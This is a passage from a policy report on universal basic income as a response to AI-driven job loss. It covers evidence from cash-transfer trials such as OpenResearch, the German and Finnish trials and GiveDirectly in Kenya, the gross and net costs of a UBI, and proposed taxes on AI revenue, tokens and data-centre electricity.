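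Whether employers respond by raising pay or by automating depends on what machines can do. Suppose a company pays each data entry clerk $36,000 and keeps them because replacing each one with software would cost $38,000. If a UBI forces it to pay $40,000 to keep them, it buys the software. A hospital that has to offer its cleaners more can't do the same, because no machine can clean a crowded ward. By making it easier for people to refuse jobs, a UBI would therefore tend to raise pay for drudgery that is hard to automate and speed up the loss of routine office work.

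Pay could fall in jobs that people enjoy. Van Parijs describes a UBI as a subsidy to workers, which lets them accept lower wages or shorter hours if they like the job. A museum might then find it easier to hire assistants at low wages, while a slaughterhouse might have to pay more.

The argument also depends on the size of the payment. In 2000 Van Parijs suggested that the United States could begin with about $250 a month, which would not let anyone refuse work for long. Even $1,000 a month would mainly give people time to look for a better job. If AI displaced many office workers, more people would compete for the remaining jobs, and a UBI might restore only some of the bargaining power that workers had lost.

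Widerquist expects low-paid workers to gain from both the payment and higher wages. Some people whose extra tax exceeds their UBI could also gain. If their wages rose by $3,000 and the extra tax exceeded their UBI by $2,000, they would be $1,000 better off. He accepts that highly paid workers would probably lose.

A common objection is that somebody still has to do the dull work. Widerquist replies that owners of land and businesses need workers and will raise wages until enough people return. The cash experiments address how many people would leave work in the first place. Higher wages might make services such as home care too expensive for some families that need them.

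Higher pay for unpleasant work may not make a UBI fair either. Birnbaum (2011), in *Should surfers be ostracized?*, describes the objection that a UBI involves "structural exploitation" because it is affordable only if some people do necessary tasks that nearly everyone dislikes equally. Widerquist answers that those people could live on the UBI too, so if they work, they must prefer the job and its pay. This answer holds only for people who qualify for the UBI. Van Parijs would pay it to permanent residents but not to temporary migrants, so employers might hire migrants for the work that everyone else could now refuse.

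### Whether AI companies owe the public a share

A newer argument applies Paine's reasoning to text. AI companies profit from language models that learned from books, articles and online posts by millions of people, most of whom received nothing for this use. Proponents say the companies should pay everyone an equal dividend, since nobody can trace how much each sentence contributed. *Philippe Van Parijs Replies* cites a broader principle from Simon, that society jointly owns a significant part of the physical and intellectual resources it uses to produce things.

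The comparison with land is imperfect because Paine wanted to compensate people who could no longer use the land, whereas people can still use a book after a model has learned from it. People also learn from one another's writing without owing a share of their later earnings. A supporter can reply that no human reader can compete with every writer at once. If a company trained a model on its support agents' old emails and then dismissed them, the agents would have a real complaint that their own work had been used to replace them.

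The complaint that AI companies trained models on people's writing without paying for it supports paying the writers, not everyone equally. A novelist contributed more text than someone who never wrote anything, so royalties or licence fees seem to fit the argument better than a UBI. Writers also live all over the world, which makes it hard to justify a dividend for the citizens of one country.

The payments could also be small. If AI companies made $200 billion a year in profit and a court decided that a tenth of it came from the training text, each person's annual share would be about $59 if the money were split among 340 million Americans, or $2.50 if it were split among 8 billion people.

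Mureithi (2026) argues more broadly in *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income* that the gains from AI should not go only to technology companies, investors and shareholders. This argument would apply even if the companies had paid for all the text used to train their models, and it could justify a much larger dividend because it does not limit the amount to what the text was worth.

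## What cash experiments show about work and wellbeing

Governments, charities and researchers have tested regular cash payments since 1968, mainly to find out whether recipients work less. In the most thorough American trial, recipients worked about 5 per cent less than a comparison group. Their wellbeing improved at first, but the improvement had disappeared by the second year. Recipients in a German trial showed no clear fall in work and a large, lasting improvement in wellbeing. Nobody has tested a permanent, tax-funded payment to everyone in a rich country.

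### Why a payment might reduce work

Economists distinguish two reasons why a payment might lead people to work less. The income effect is that people with more money can afford more free time. The substitution effect is that people work less when an extra hour of work adds less to their income, for example because a benefit shrinks as they earn or a tax takes part of their pay.

Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour and pays no other taxes.

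| Scheme | Monthly income without work | Gain from an extra hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | $0 | $20 |
| $1,000 a month from a charity | $1,000 | $20 |
| Negative income tax that withdraws half of earnings | $1,000 | $10 |
| UBI with a 25 per cent tax on earnings | $1,000 | $15 |

The charity's money doesn't change the reward for working, so only the income effect could lead the clerk to work less. The negative income tax and the tax-funded UBI would have both an income effect and a substitution effect.

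Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, report the argument that a payment could also increase work by covering the childcare or transport people need to take a job. It could let people search longer and find a better job, which would reduce work at first but raise their pay later.

The main studies differ in which of these effects they can detect.

| Study | Who received money | Payment | Comparison group | What it can detect |
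|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negative income tax trials, 1968–1982 | Families on low incomes | A guaranteed minimum that shrank as they earned, mostly for three to five years | Similar families outside the scheme | Income and substitution effects |
| Finland, 2017–2018 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25–58 | €560 a month for two years, replacing a similar benefit | Others on the old benefit | A higher reward for working, with no duty to look for work |
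| OpenResearch, US, 2020–2023 | 1,000 people aged 21–40 on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | 2,000 people who received $50 a month | Income effect |
| Germany, 2021–2024 | 107 people aged 21–40 who lived alone | €1,200 a month for three years | 1,580 similar people | Income effect |
| Kenya, from 2018 | Every adult in 44 villages | About $22.50 a month for 12 years | 100 villages without payments | Income effect and changes in the local economy |
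| Alaska, from 1982 | Nearly all residents | A yearly dividend, $1,606 in 2019 | Other states | Income effect and changes in the state economy |

### Trials that changed the reward for working

The American negative income tax trials took place in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle and Denver. They guaranteed families a minimum income of roughly half to one and a half times the poverty line. For each dollar a family earned, the payment fell by 30 to 80 cents.

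The economist Philip Robins combined the results in 1985. Husbands worked about two weeks a year less than those in the comparison group, and wives and single mothers about three weeks less. That was a fall of roughly 5 per cent for husbands and a larger percentage for women, who worked fewer hours to begin with. The trials had few consistent effects on health, although babies born to high-risk mothers in Gary weighed more.

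These results have serious weaknesses. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) lists errors in how the trials assigned families, high dropout rates and misreported income. Misreporting probably exaggerated the fall in work, since families who hid some of their earnings received larger payments. Payments also fell steeply as earnings rose, but only during the trial, so parents could take time off while it cost them less income and return to work once the trial ended.

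Some effects may have outlasted the payments. In 2018 the economists David Price and Jae Song used Social Security records to follow up the Seattle and Denver participants after four decades. Adults who had received payments for three or five years earned an average of $1,800 a year less after the trial, mostly because they earned less between the ages of 50 and 60. They were more likely to apply for disability benefits, but not significantly more likely to get them. Their children were no worse off. A short trial may therefore miss part of the effect on lifetime earnings.

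In the Finnish trial, the government replaced a basic unemployment benefit with a payment of about the same size, which people kept if they found a job. Payments under a negative income tax, by contrast, shrink as people earn more. People who stayed unemployed got no extra money, so the trial can't show whether extra money reduces work. It mainly tested whether more people would take jobs if working paid better and they didn't have to look for work.

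Employment did not clearly change in the first year. In the second year, recipients worked about 78 days and the comparison group about 73. However, the government had tightened the rules for other unemployed people in January 2018, so researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from the basic income. The result is mildly reassuring for critics who expected people to stop looking for work without an obligation, but disappointing for supporters who hoped that better incentives would get many more people into jobs.

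Recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group. Only 31 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the comparison group answered the survey. If people who were pleased with the trial were more likely to reply, the survey overstated the benefit.

### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

The OpenResearch trial is the best American evidence on how people respond to extra money alone. Its participants had household incomes of at most three times the poverty line in 2019, and about $30,000 on average. At the start, 58 per cent had a job and about 20 per cent had a bachelor's degree. Researchers chose the 1,000 recipients at random, and 96 per cent of participants answered the last main survey. Pathways to Work, a US government guide to research on employment programmes, rates the study's design "High".

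| Outcome | Recipients compared with the $50 group |
|---|---|
| Share in work | 3.9 percentage points lower |
| Participant's working week | 1.4 hours shorter |
| Participant's and partner's working weeks combined | 2.4 hours shorter |
| Participant's yearly income, without the payments | $1,800 lower |
| Household's yearly income, without the payments | $3,300 lower |
| Average spell without work | 0.8 months longer, from 7.8 months |
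| Hourly pay of people in work | No clear difference |
| Wellbeing | Higher in the first year, no clear difference afterwards |

Incomes rose in both groups during the trial, but the recipients' own incomes grew more slowly. The $1,800 is the gap between the groups and does not mean that recipients earned less than before.

Recipients got $950 a month more than the comparison group, or $11,400 a year. The loss of income for each extra dollar was therefore

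participant: 1,800 / 11,400 = 16 cents

household: 3,300 / 11,400 = 29 cents

Each extra dollar therefore left a household about 71 cents better off, before any change in taxes. Working 1.4 fewer hours a week adds up to 73 fewer hours a year, or one hour less work for every $157 of extra money.

The household estimate is less certain than the individual one. When researchers asked for one overall figure, participants' answers implied that household income was $4,200 lower, or 37 cents per dollar. Vivalt and colleagues reduced this to $3,300 because the same kind of question had overstated the fall in participants' own income. With either estimate, looking only at the recipient would miss much of the response, since partners also worked less.

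The estimated fall in employment also depends on the data. It was 2.2 percentage points in the surveys and 6.6 in official earnings records, which leave out most freelance and gig work. The researchers prefer their combined estimate of 3.9 points. If each person counted in that fall would otherwise have worked 40 hours a week, average weekly hours would drop by about 1.6, which could explain the whole reduction in hours. This fits the jobs participants had, since 44 per cent of those employed at the start wanted to work more or fewer hours, which suggests that many could not choose their hours freely.

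Vivalt and colleagues asked participants to record their activities in a phone app on two randomly chosen days a month. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and a little more on travel other than commuting and on managing their finances. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or improving their skills.

The money did not lead to better jobs, and the results rule out a rise in hourly pay of more than 60 cents. Recipients were more likely to look for work but applied for fewer jobs. They became more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so did not clearly increase. Recipients in their twenties may have spent more time in education, although this result could be due to chance.

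Recipients' mental health improved in the first year, but by the second it was no better than the comparison group's. Physical health did not improve, including on measures from blood tests. Recipients were 4.3 percentage points more likely to report a disability, up from 31 per cent. This may be because they saw doctors more often and received more diagnoses, although *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?* quotes the trial's health paper as finding no apparent improvement in access to medical care. People without a job may also be more inclined to describe a health problem as a disability.

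*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents who received cash spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. These parents also reported more stress and developmental difficulties in their children, perhaps because they were watching more closely. The children's education did not substantially improve.

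Both sides cite these results. In Semafor, Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute points out that recipients in American trials worked less, had more leisure and showed little evidence of lasting gains in mental health. Mureithi argues that a drop of 1.3 to 1.4 working hours a week counts against the claim that unconditional payments inevitably make people unwilling to work. Mureithi also notes that more than half of the extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport.

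Both descriptions are accurate. A fall of about 5 per cent is far from a mass exit from work, especially given that the payments raised average household income by about 40 per cent. Time without work also increased much less than research on unemployment benefits would predict for a similar amount of money. This may be because people lose those benefits when they take a job, whereas recipients in the trial kept their $1,000.

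The critics' best evidence is that recipients did not get better jobs or more training to make up for the lost earnings. Supporters can reply that recipients chose time off when they could afford it, so they presumably valued it. But donors paid for that time off in the trial, whereas taxpayers would pay for it under a UBI, and people who accept the reciprocity objection would give its value to recipients less weight.

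### Why the German results look different

The German trial paid people who lived alone and had net monthly incomes between €1,100 and €2,600. Over two million people applied. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, found almost the same employment rate among recipients as in the comparison group. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, nearly the same reduction as in the American trial, but with only 107 recipients, the reduction could be due to chance.

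| | OpenResearch | German trial |
|---|---|---|
| Share in work | 3.9 points lower | 0.3 points lower, with a margin of about 5 points either way |
| Weekly hours | 1.4 lower | 1.3 lower, could be chance |
| Fall in income from work per dollar or euro paid | 16 cents | 12 cents, could be chance |
| Mental health | No lasting improvement | 0.31 standard deviations better |

The German figure of 12 cents is the fall in what employers spent on recipients' pay and contributions, while the American figure also includes small changes in other income. The German margin of error runs from a fall of about 30 cents to a rise of 6 cents. The trial doesn't show that Germans respond differently from Americans, because its result is consistent with no effect or with a larger effect than the American one.

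Slightly shorter hours also affect public budgets. Bernhard and colleagues estimate that the government lost about €90 a month in taxes and social insurance contributions per recipient, or roughly 7.5 per cent of the payment. This result could also be due to chance, but a government planning a UBI would have to budget for a similar loss on top of the payments.

The difference in wellbeing is harder to dismiss. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler et al., 2025) found that recipients' mental health improved by 0.31 standard deviations and life satisfaction by 0.43. If mental health follows a bell curve, the typical recipient moved to about the 62nd percentile of the comparison group. With 107 recipients, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so the true improvement in mental health could be as small as 0.1, but the American trial rules out an improvement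 above 0.03.

Bohmann and colleagues suggest that control over the money explains part of this. American recipients lived in households of about three people, so $1,000 came to roughly $333 each if shared, while every German recipient had €1,200 to spend alone. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and stronger benefits, which may leave recipients more money for changes they want to make in their lives. German recipients spent 1.3 hours a week more with friends, slept longer and felt more in control of their lives.

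The improvement in wellbeing was almost as large 18 months after the payments ended. Savings may be part of the reason. Recipients reported saving about a third of the money, or €14,400 over three years. In the American trial, recipients appear to have spent nearly all the money as it arrived.

The German results are self-reported, and about half of the participants supported a UBI before the trial began. Some recipients may have given positive answers to help the cause, while people in the comparison group may have been disappointed not to be chosen. Bohmann and colleagues think these explanations are unlikely to account for the results. A larger trial with people who had not volunteered for a well-known basic income project would be more convincing.

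Nearly all of the German participants already had jobs, and most continued working. They received the money while still having the status and structured day that a job provides. Their wellbeing improved, but a clerk who receives the same payment after losing a job may not benefit in the same way.

### Small pilots and their conflicting averages

From February 2019 to January 2021, Stockton, California, paid $500 a month to 131 people living in neighbourhoods where incomes were no higher than the city's median. In the first year, recipients' finances and mental health improved and more of them worked full-time. The pandemic then disrupted jobs and brought emergency payments to both recipients and the comparison group, and most of the differences in health and finances between the two groups disappeared.

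Corinth and Mayhew estimate that Stockton's pilot raised employment by 7 percentage points over its full length. But with 131 recipients and 200 people in the comparison group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 11 points in either direction. Even the first-year results cover too short a period to show whether the improvements would have faded, as they did in the OpenResearch trial.

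Many cities followed Stockton, although some states have since banned such programmes. Corinth and Mayhew counted 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid a total of $481 million to about 41,000 people. Only 30 had randomly chosen groups and published results on employment. Employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across those 30, but fell by an average of 3.2 points in the four with at least 500 recipients.

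The average for all 30 pilots gives a pilot with 110 recipients as much weight as one with 3,202. Weighting the pilots by number of recipients turns the rise of 0.8 points into a fall of about 0.4. That figure isn't reliable either, since it depends heavily on the Los Angeles pilot, which lost 55 per cent of its sample. On average, the pilots for which Corinth and Mayhew could calculate a dropout rate lost 37 per cent of their participants. If recipients who found work answered surveys more often than those who didn't, a pilot would appear to increase employment even if it had no effect.

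The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. The organisation campaigns for guaranteed income and helped fund the Stockton pilot. Its review combines randomised trials with weaker designs and recipients' accounts. Those accounts can show how cash helped someone find a job, but not how many people would have found one anyway. The larger trials are better evidence of the average effect on employment, and they suggest no change or a modest fall.

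Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) describes pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that drew attention in October 2026. With funding from Google, they paid about $1,300 a month for a year. New York Times reporters followed several recipients. One, a mother in Santa Cruz attending community college, used the money to help support her toddler, and later her mother and sister, who moved in after her grandfather died. Others took their children to an amusement park or had dinner out.

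These accounts show benefits that employment figures don't measure, and how a payment to one person can support four. They provide no evidence on whether recipients worked less than they would have without the money.

### Payments to a whole state or village

Nearly every Alaska resident receives the state's dividend, so it can show what happens when people's neighbours get money too, which trials that pay scattered individuals can't. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states, chosen to resemble Alaska before the dividend began. According to a summary by Bernhard and colleagues, the dividend had no effect on employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points.

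Spending from the dividend may create enough jobs in local shops and services to offset any reduction in how much people want to work, which is the explanation Jones and Marinescu favour. The dividend is also small. If Alaskans reduced their earnings by 16 cents for each dollar they received, as OpenResearch participants did, a dividend of $1,606 would lower each person's yearly earnings by only about $260, which would be hard to detect across a state.

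Other researchers have found a larger response. Corinth and Mayhew cite a study by Feinberg and Kuehn in which a 10 per cent rise in income from the dividend led men to work about 1.5 per cent less and married women about 1.8 per cent less. Alaska's experience is therefore good evidence that a small permanent payment does not cause a collapse in work, but weak evidence about the effects of $1,000 a month. Jones and Marinescu did not study health or wellbeing.

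In Kenya, the American charity GiveDirectly is making monthly payments to every adult in 44 villages for 12 years. Adults in another 80 villages received the same monthly amount for only two years, and those in 71 others received about $500 each at once. In 2023, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported results from about two years into the payments. People in the villages with long-term payments worked as much as those in the comparison villages but shifted from wage jobs to self-employment. They started more businesses and earned more from them.

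The two-year payments had smaller economic effects than the 12-year ones, even though both groups had received the same amount so far. People apparently invest more if they expect payments to continue. Lump sums did at least as well as the long-term payments, probably because a shopkeeper can buy stock more easily with $500 than with $22.50 a month.

An earlier survey, during the pandemic, found that recipients were less likely to go hungry and slightly less likely to be depressed. Research in other poor countries has found similar benefits. *Cash transfers*, a review that combined 37 studies with 112,245 participants, found that the transfers improved mental health and wellbeing by an average of 0.10 standard deviations after about two years. It found no significant harm to neighbours who received nothing.

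The Kenyan results are encouraging for villages where people lack the money to start a business. They provide little evidence about office workers in rich countries, most of whom don't have a small farm or shop to invest in.

### What the trials cannot show

Short trials probably understate how much a permanent basic income would change work in the long run. Someone who expects $1,000 a month for three years would be unwise to give up a career for it, but a permanent payment could lead more people to retire early, train for several years or turn down work they dislike. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, three years of payments are worth about $34,000 today, while 50 years are worth about $309,000. According to standard theory, people with the three-year payment should save most of it and barely change how much they work.

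OpenResearch participants used nearly all of the money during the trial, on goods or free time, whereas the theory implied that they would use only about 10 per cent. If people treat a monthly payment as money for that month, their response to a permanent payment may be closer to the trial result than the theory suggests. The effect of a permanent payment on wellbeing is uncertain. It would give more security, but recipients might get used to it, as they seem to have done in the American trial.

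A trial that pays only some people may not show the effects of paying everyone. A recipient who leaves a job in a trial still has friends who work and may feel judged for not working. If everyone received the money, not working might become more acceptable, and free time would be more enjoyable if friends had more of it too. Trials may therefore understate the fall in work. They may also overstate the improvement in wellbeing if part of it comes from being better off than one's neighbours, although unemployed people might benefit if paying everyone reduced stigma.

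Donors or existing public budgets paid for the recent trials in rich countries, so participants did not face the higher taxes that a UBI would probably need. Those taxes would reduce the reward for an extra hour of work, giving people a reason to work less that was absent from the trials. They would also leave many better-paid people with less money than before. The trials therefore tend to understate the fall in work and overstate the average benefit of a tax-funded UBI. Economists have to use simulations to estimate the size of these errors, which depends on the tax.

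If 1,000 people in a trial across two large states work a little less, no employer has to raise pay. If millions did, the higher wages that Widerquist expects might draw some of them back, and trials would then overstate the fall in work. Wages could also fall in pleasant jobs, which Bernhard and colleagues allow for in their model.

Prices create a similar problem. One recipient who can afford another $200 in rent has no effect on a city's rents, but if every tenant had the extra money and builders added few homes, landlords could take much of it by raising rents. Trials would then overstate how much better off tenants would be. Extra spending could also create jobs, as it may have done in Alaska, in which case a trial would underestimate total employment.

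None of the main studies paid people because automation had taken their jobs. OpenResearch recruited adults on low incomes, the German trial mostly paid people in work, and the Finnish participants were already unemployed. In exploratory comparisons, OpenResearch participants with a bachelor's degree showed no clear fall in earnings, which suggests that graduates might respond less, but those who began with higher incomes cut back more, so office workers might respond more strongly.

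A displaced clerk might use the money to hold out for a suitable job, and so stay unemployed longer than the trials suggest. But if automation had left too few jobs, someone else would take the job the clerk turned down, and estimates from a normal job market would overstate the harm of people working less.

The trials may also understate how much cash helps after a sudden loss. The Economic Security Project argues that cash is more valuable at moments of disruption than average results suggest. It reports that homelessness fell from 13 to 1 per cent within a year among young people in New York City who received cash on leaving foster care. Some would have found housing anyway. Still, $1,000 is likely to do more for someone who has just lost their wages and may miss the rent than for someone with a steady income.

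In March 2026, a programme called the AI Dividend began paying workers harmed by AI. De Boer writes in *Laid Off by AI?* that it is for people such as call centre staff, copywriters and journalists. Two non-profits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, planned to give 25 to 50 people $1,000 a month for a year. BIEN (2026) reports that the non-profits had $300,000, enough to pay 25 people for the year, and hoped to distribute $3 million in 2026 with contributions from AI companies. BIEN also says the programme does not meet BIEN's definition of a basic income.

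The programme's recipients resemble the workers this debate is about more closely than those in any earlier trial, but there are too few of them to measure an effect on employment. Even if 50 recipients had a randomly chosen comparison group of 50, the difference in their employment rates would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The programme also offers mentoring and project work, which would make it hard to tell whether the cash or the other help got someone back into a job.

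## What a basic income would cost and how it could be paid for

Unlike the trials, a permanent UBI would need new taxes. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion a year before taxes recovered any of it. The amount transferred from some people to others would be much smaller, because most people would pay back part or all of what they received. The taxes on AI that politicians proposed in 2026 would raise only a tiny part of the money.

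### Gross cost and net cost

The gross cost of a UBI is the payment multiplied by the number of people who receive it. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the gross cost is

270 million × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion a year

The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) for July estimated federal receipts of $5.48 trillion for the fiscal year that ended in September. The UBI would cost 59 per cent of that. Receipts already did not cover spending, and The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that the government borrowed about $2.0 trillion in the first 11 months of the year.

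The net cost of a UBI is the amount it moves from people who pay more in tax to fund it than they receive to people who receive more than they pay. Suppose a country of four people funds a UBI of $12,000 each with a 30 per cent flat tax on earnings.

| Earnings | Tax | UBI | Gain or loss | Disposable income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | +$6,000 | $26,000 |
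| $40,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| $100,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 | −$18,000 | $82,000 |

The tax exactly covers the gross cost of $48,000, but the net transfer is only $18,000, from the richest person to the two poorest. The person earning $40,000 breaks even, paying $12,000 in tax and getting the same amount back.

In 2017, Widerquist used this reasoning to estimate that a UBI of $12,000 per adult and $6,000 per child would have a net cost of $539 billion a year, about a sixth of its gross cost. The estimate is low partly because he assumed a heavy tax on low earners. Net receivers would lose half of every dollar they earned, so a single adult would break even at $24,000. At a 30 per cent rate, the break-even point would be $40,000, and many more people would be net receivers.

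The gross cost of a UBI exaggerates how much it redistributes, as supporters say, but the gross cost still determines the tax rate and therefore the reward for working. The person on $40,000 neither gains nor loses overall, but keeps only 70 cents of each extra dollar they earn.

### The same incomes from a negative income tax

A negative income tax with the same guarantee and rate pays each person $12,000 minus 30 per cent of their earnings. If the result is below zero, the person owes that amount in tax. Under both schemes

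disposable income = $12,000 + 0.7 × earnings

Under a negative income tax, the person earning $20,000 receives one payment of $6,000, instead of a $12,000 UBI and a $6,000 tax bill. The person earning $100,000 pays $18,000 in tax. Everyone has the same final income and gains as much from an extra hour of work as under the UBI, but the government collects $18,000 instead of $48,000. Someone who likes this negative income tax but finds the UBI unaffordable must therefore be objecting to how the money moves.

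The payment method affects how soon people get the money. Suppose the clerk on $40,000 loses the job at the end of June. Under a UBI, the clerk keeps receiving $1,000 a month and stops paying tax when the wage stops. Under a negative income tax based on yearly earnings, the government would owe the clerk $6,000 but might not pay it until the clerk filed a tax return the following spring. The government could assess people monthly instead, but officials would then need up-to-date earnings for everyone near the threshold and would have to ask for money back whenever they overpaid.

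A negative income tax would also miss more people than a UBI. About a fifth of Americans who qualify for the earned income tax credit, a wage top-up paid through the tax return, do not claim it. A UBI needs only a list of residents and a way to pay them, though people without a bank account or a fixed address could still miss out. The tax office would not save much work under a UBI, because it would still have to measure incomes to collect the tax.

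The political effects are harder to judge. A UBI makes the state look much bigger, which makes the policy easy for opponents to attack. But it also gives every voter a visible payment to defend, whereas a negative income tax would pay only people with low incomes.

### A decent payment, a tolerable tax and existing benefits

Most people who like the idea of a UBI want it to be high enough to live on, want taxes to stay tolerable, and don't want anyone on existing benefits to lose out. It is hard to have all three. If a flat tax on income pays for everything,

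tax rate = rate needed for other spending + (payment / average taxable income)

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) estimate that a flat tax of about 31 per cent on personal income would raise what all American taxes raise now. They put personal income at roughly 80 per cent of GDP. With GDP of about $32 trillion, personal income is around $95,000 per adult, so each $950 a year of UBI per adult adds one percentage point to the tax rate.

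| Monthly payment to each adult | Gross cost a year | Flat tax rate if other spending stays |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | $0.81 trillion | 34% |
| $1,000 | $3.24 trillion | 44% |
| $1,304 (poverty guideline for one person, 2025) | $4.23 trillion | 48% |
| $2,000 | $6.48 trillion | 57% |

These rates would be enough only if nobody earned less because of the tax. With a payment of $1,000 a month, people would keep 56 cents of an extra dollar instead of 69. If incomes fell by 0.25 per cent for each 1 per cent drop in that amount, the tax rate would have to be about 47 per cent instead of 44. If they fell by 0.5 per cent, it would have to be about 53 per cent.

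The government could keep the tax rate down by abolishing existing benefits, but some people would lose a lot. A retired American on an average Social Security pension gets roughly $2,000 a month, so replacing the pension with a UBI of $1,000 a month would cut that payment by about half.

Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the United States and Advanced Countries*, calculated that giving every adult $12,000 would cost about $3 trillion, or 75 per cent of federal spending in 2017. Leaving out people over 65 would cut the cost by about a fifth. Abolishing every transfer programme would still not have covered the cost. Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid (the pension and health programmes) also meet needs that a flat payment would not. Compared with existing programmes, a UBI would send a much larger share of the money to middle-income households and to people without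 children or disabilities.

In *Basic income as a policy option* (2017), the OECD, a research body whose members are mostly rich countries, instead held the budget fixed. It asked how large a payment four countries could afford if they abolished tax-free allowances and most benefits for people of working age.

| | Affordable payment per adult, monthly | Compared with the poverty line |
|---|---|---|
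| Finland | €527 | About half |
| France | €456 | About half |
| United Kingdom | £230 | About a third |
| Italy | €158 | About a fifth |

In the OECD's simulation of a budget-neutral UBI, poverty rose in Finland, France and Britain. Those who became poorer included many people, such as the unemployed and early retirees, whose old benefits were worth more than the new payment. Poverty fell slightly in Italy, where the old system had missed many of the poorest. A budget-neutral UBI therefore helps people most in countries where existing benefits are poorly targeted, and does harm where they are well targeted. The simulation did not account for changes in how much people work.

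### What might happen over decades

Economic models differ even on whether a UBI would make the economy larger or smaller in the long run. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, estimated in 2017 that paying every American adult $1,000 a month with borrowed money would make the economy 12.56 per cent larger after eight years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2018 that borrowing to pay $500 a month would make it about 9 per cent smaller by 2032.

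The two models start from opposite assumptions. In the Roosevelt model, the economy has idle workers and factories because people spend too little, so extra spending puts them to use. In the Penn Wharton model, government borrowing takes money that would otherwise have gone into investment. With American unemployment at 4 per cent, the Penn Wharton assumption is closer to the present situation. If AI had put a tenth of workers out of a job, the Roosevelt assumption would be more plausible, at least for a while.

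Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal basic income: A dynamic assessment*, included the effects on children. In their model, parents decide how much time and money to invest in a child's skills, and young people decide whether to go to college. A UBI set at the poverty line requires higher taxes, which reduce the reward for acquiring skills. People then invest less in skills and earn less, so the tax rate has to rise again for the next generation. Older workers without a degree gain because they receive the payment and have few years of higher taxes ahead of them, but people born later are worse off.

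This result depends on skills continuing to pay. If AI made a degree worth much less, the main long-run harm in the model would shrink. An earlier version of the paper modeled automation as a higher risk of being out of work, and suggested that a UBI could help as a temporary policy for workers whose skills had become obsolete.

Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* describes newer simulations by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, in which growth from AI at present tax rates would not leave a surplus that could fund a UBI. Without AI, federal debt would rise from 101 per cent of GDP to 175 per cent by 2056. With AI, the 2056 figure would be 39 to 49 percentage points lower, depending on the scenario, but still at least 126 per cent.

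### Why governments are looking at AI

About three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from labour. Korinek and Lockwood derive a limit on what a tax on wages can raise as labour's share of income falls. If s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when they keep less of their pay, then

maximum revenue as a share of output = s / (1 + ε × s)

With ε at 0.5, the limit is about 46 per cent of output in Anthropic's modest scenario for 2030, where labour's share is 59.4 per cent, and 37 per cent in the extreme scenario. American taxes now raise about 25 per cent of output, and the UBI would need another 10 per cent. In the extreme scenario, a tax on wages could only just raise the combined 35 per cent, at a rate of more than 75 per cent. If labour's share fell to 10 per cent, the limit would be under 10 per cent of output.

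Taxing the profits of the leading AI companies would not provide a replacement, because they do not make any. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. Their main suppliers and distributors are very profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

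A bill that Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in August 2026 would tax AI companies on either the value of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, or revenue from AI services, whichever raised more. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the rates would start at 2 per cent of token value and 3 per cent of revenue, and rise if unemployment went above 5 per cent. The money would create jobs in areas such as construction and childcare.

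On 13 October 2026, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called for a tax on AI revenue to pay for retraining and new work, for example in skilled trades and care. *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he backed away the same day, without naming a rate, a tax base or a timetable. By late November, the family minister supported an AI tax and the finance minister wanted to examine it, while the economy minister and Chancellor Friedrich Merz opposed it, according to *Debatte* (Jirmann and Hauser, 2026). *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe* (2026) reports that Wildberger by then regarded the tax only as a long-term option.

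### How much taxes on AI could raise

A 3 per cent tax on AI revenue would fund a UBI of $12,000 only if taxable revenue reached $108 trillion a year, more than three times American GDP. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, says his firm would be willing to pay 10 per cent on its tokens, but even at that rate taxable revenue would have to equal GDP.

The table compares possible sources of money. The $300 billion in AI revenue is an assumption. The electricity tax comes from a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas, which Leddy describes in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The last row uses Anthropic's scenarios for 2030.

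| Source | Yield a year | Per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity | $1.76 billion | $6.50 |
| 3% tax on $300 billion of AI revenue | $9 billion | $33 |
| 10% tax on $300 billion of AI revenue | $30 billion | $111 |
| Ending the five technology companies' 2025 tax breaks | $75 billion | $278 |
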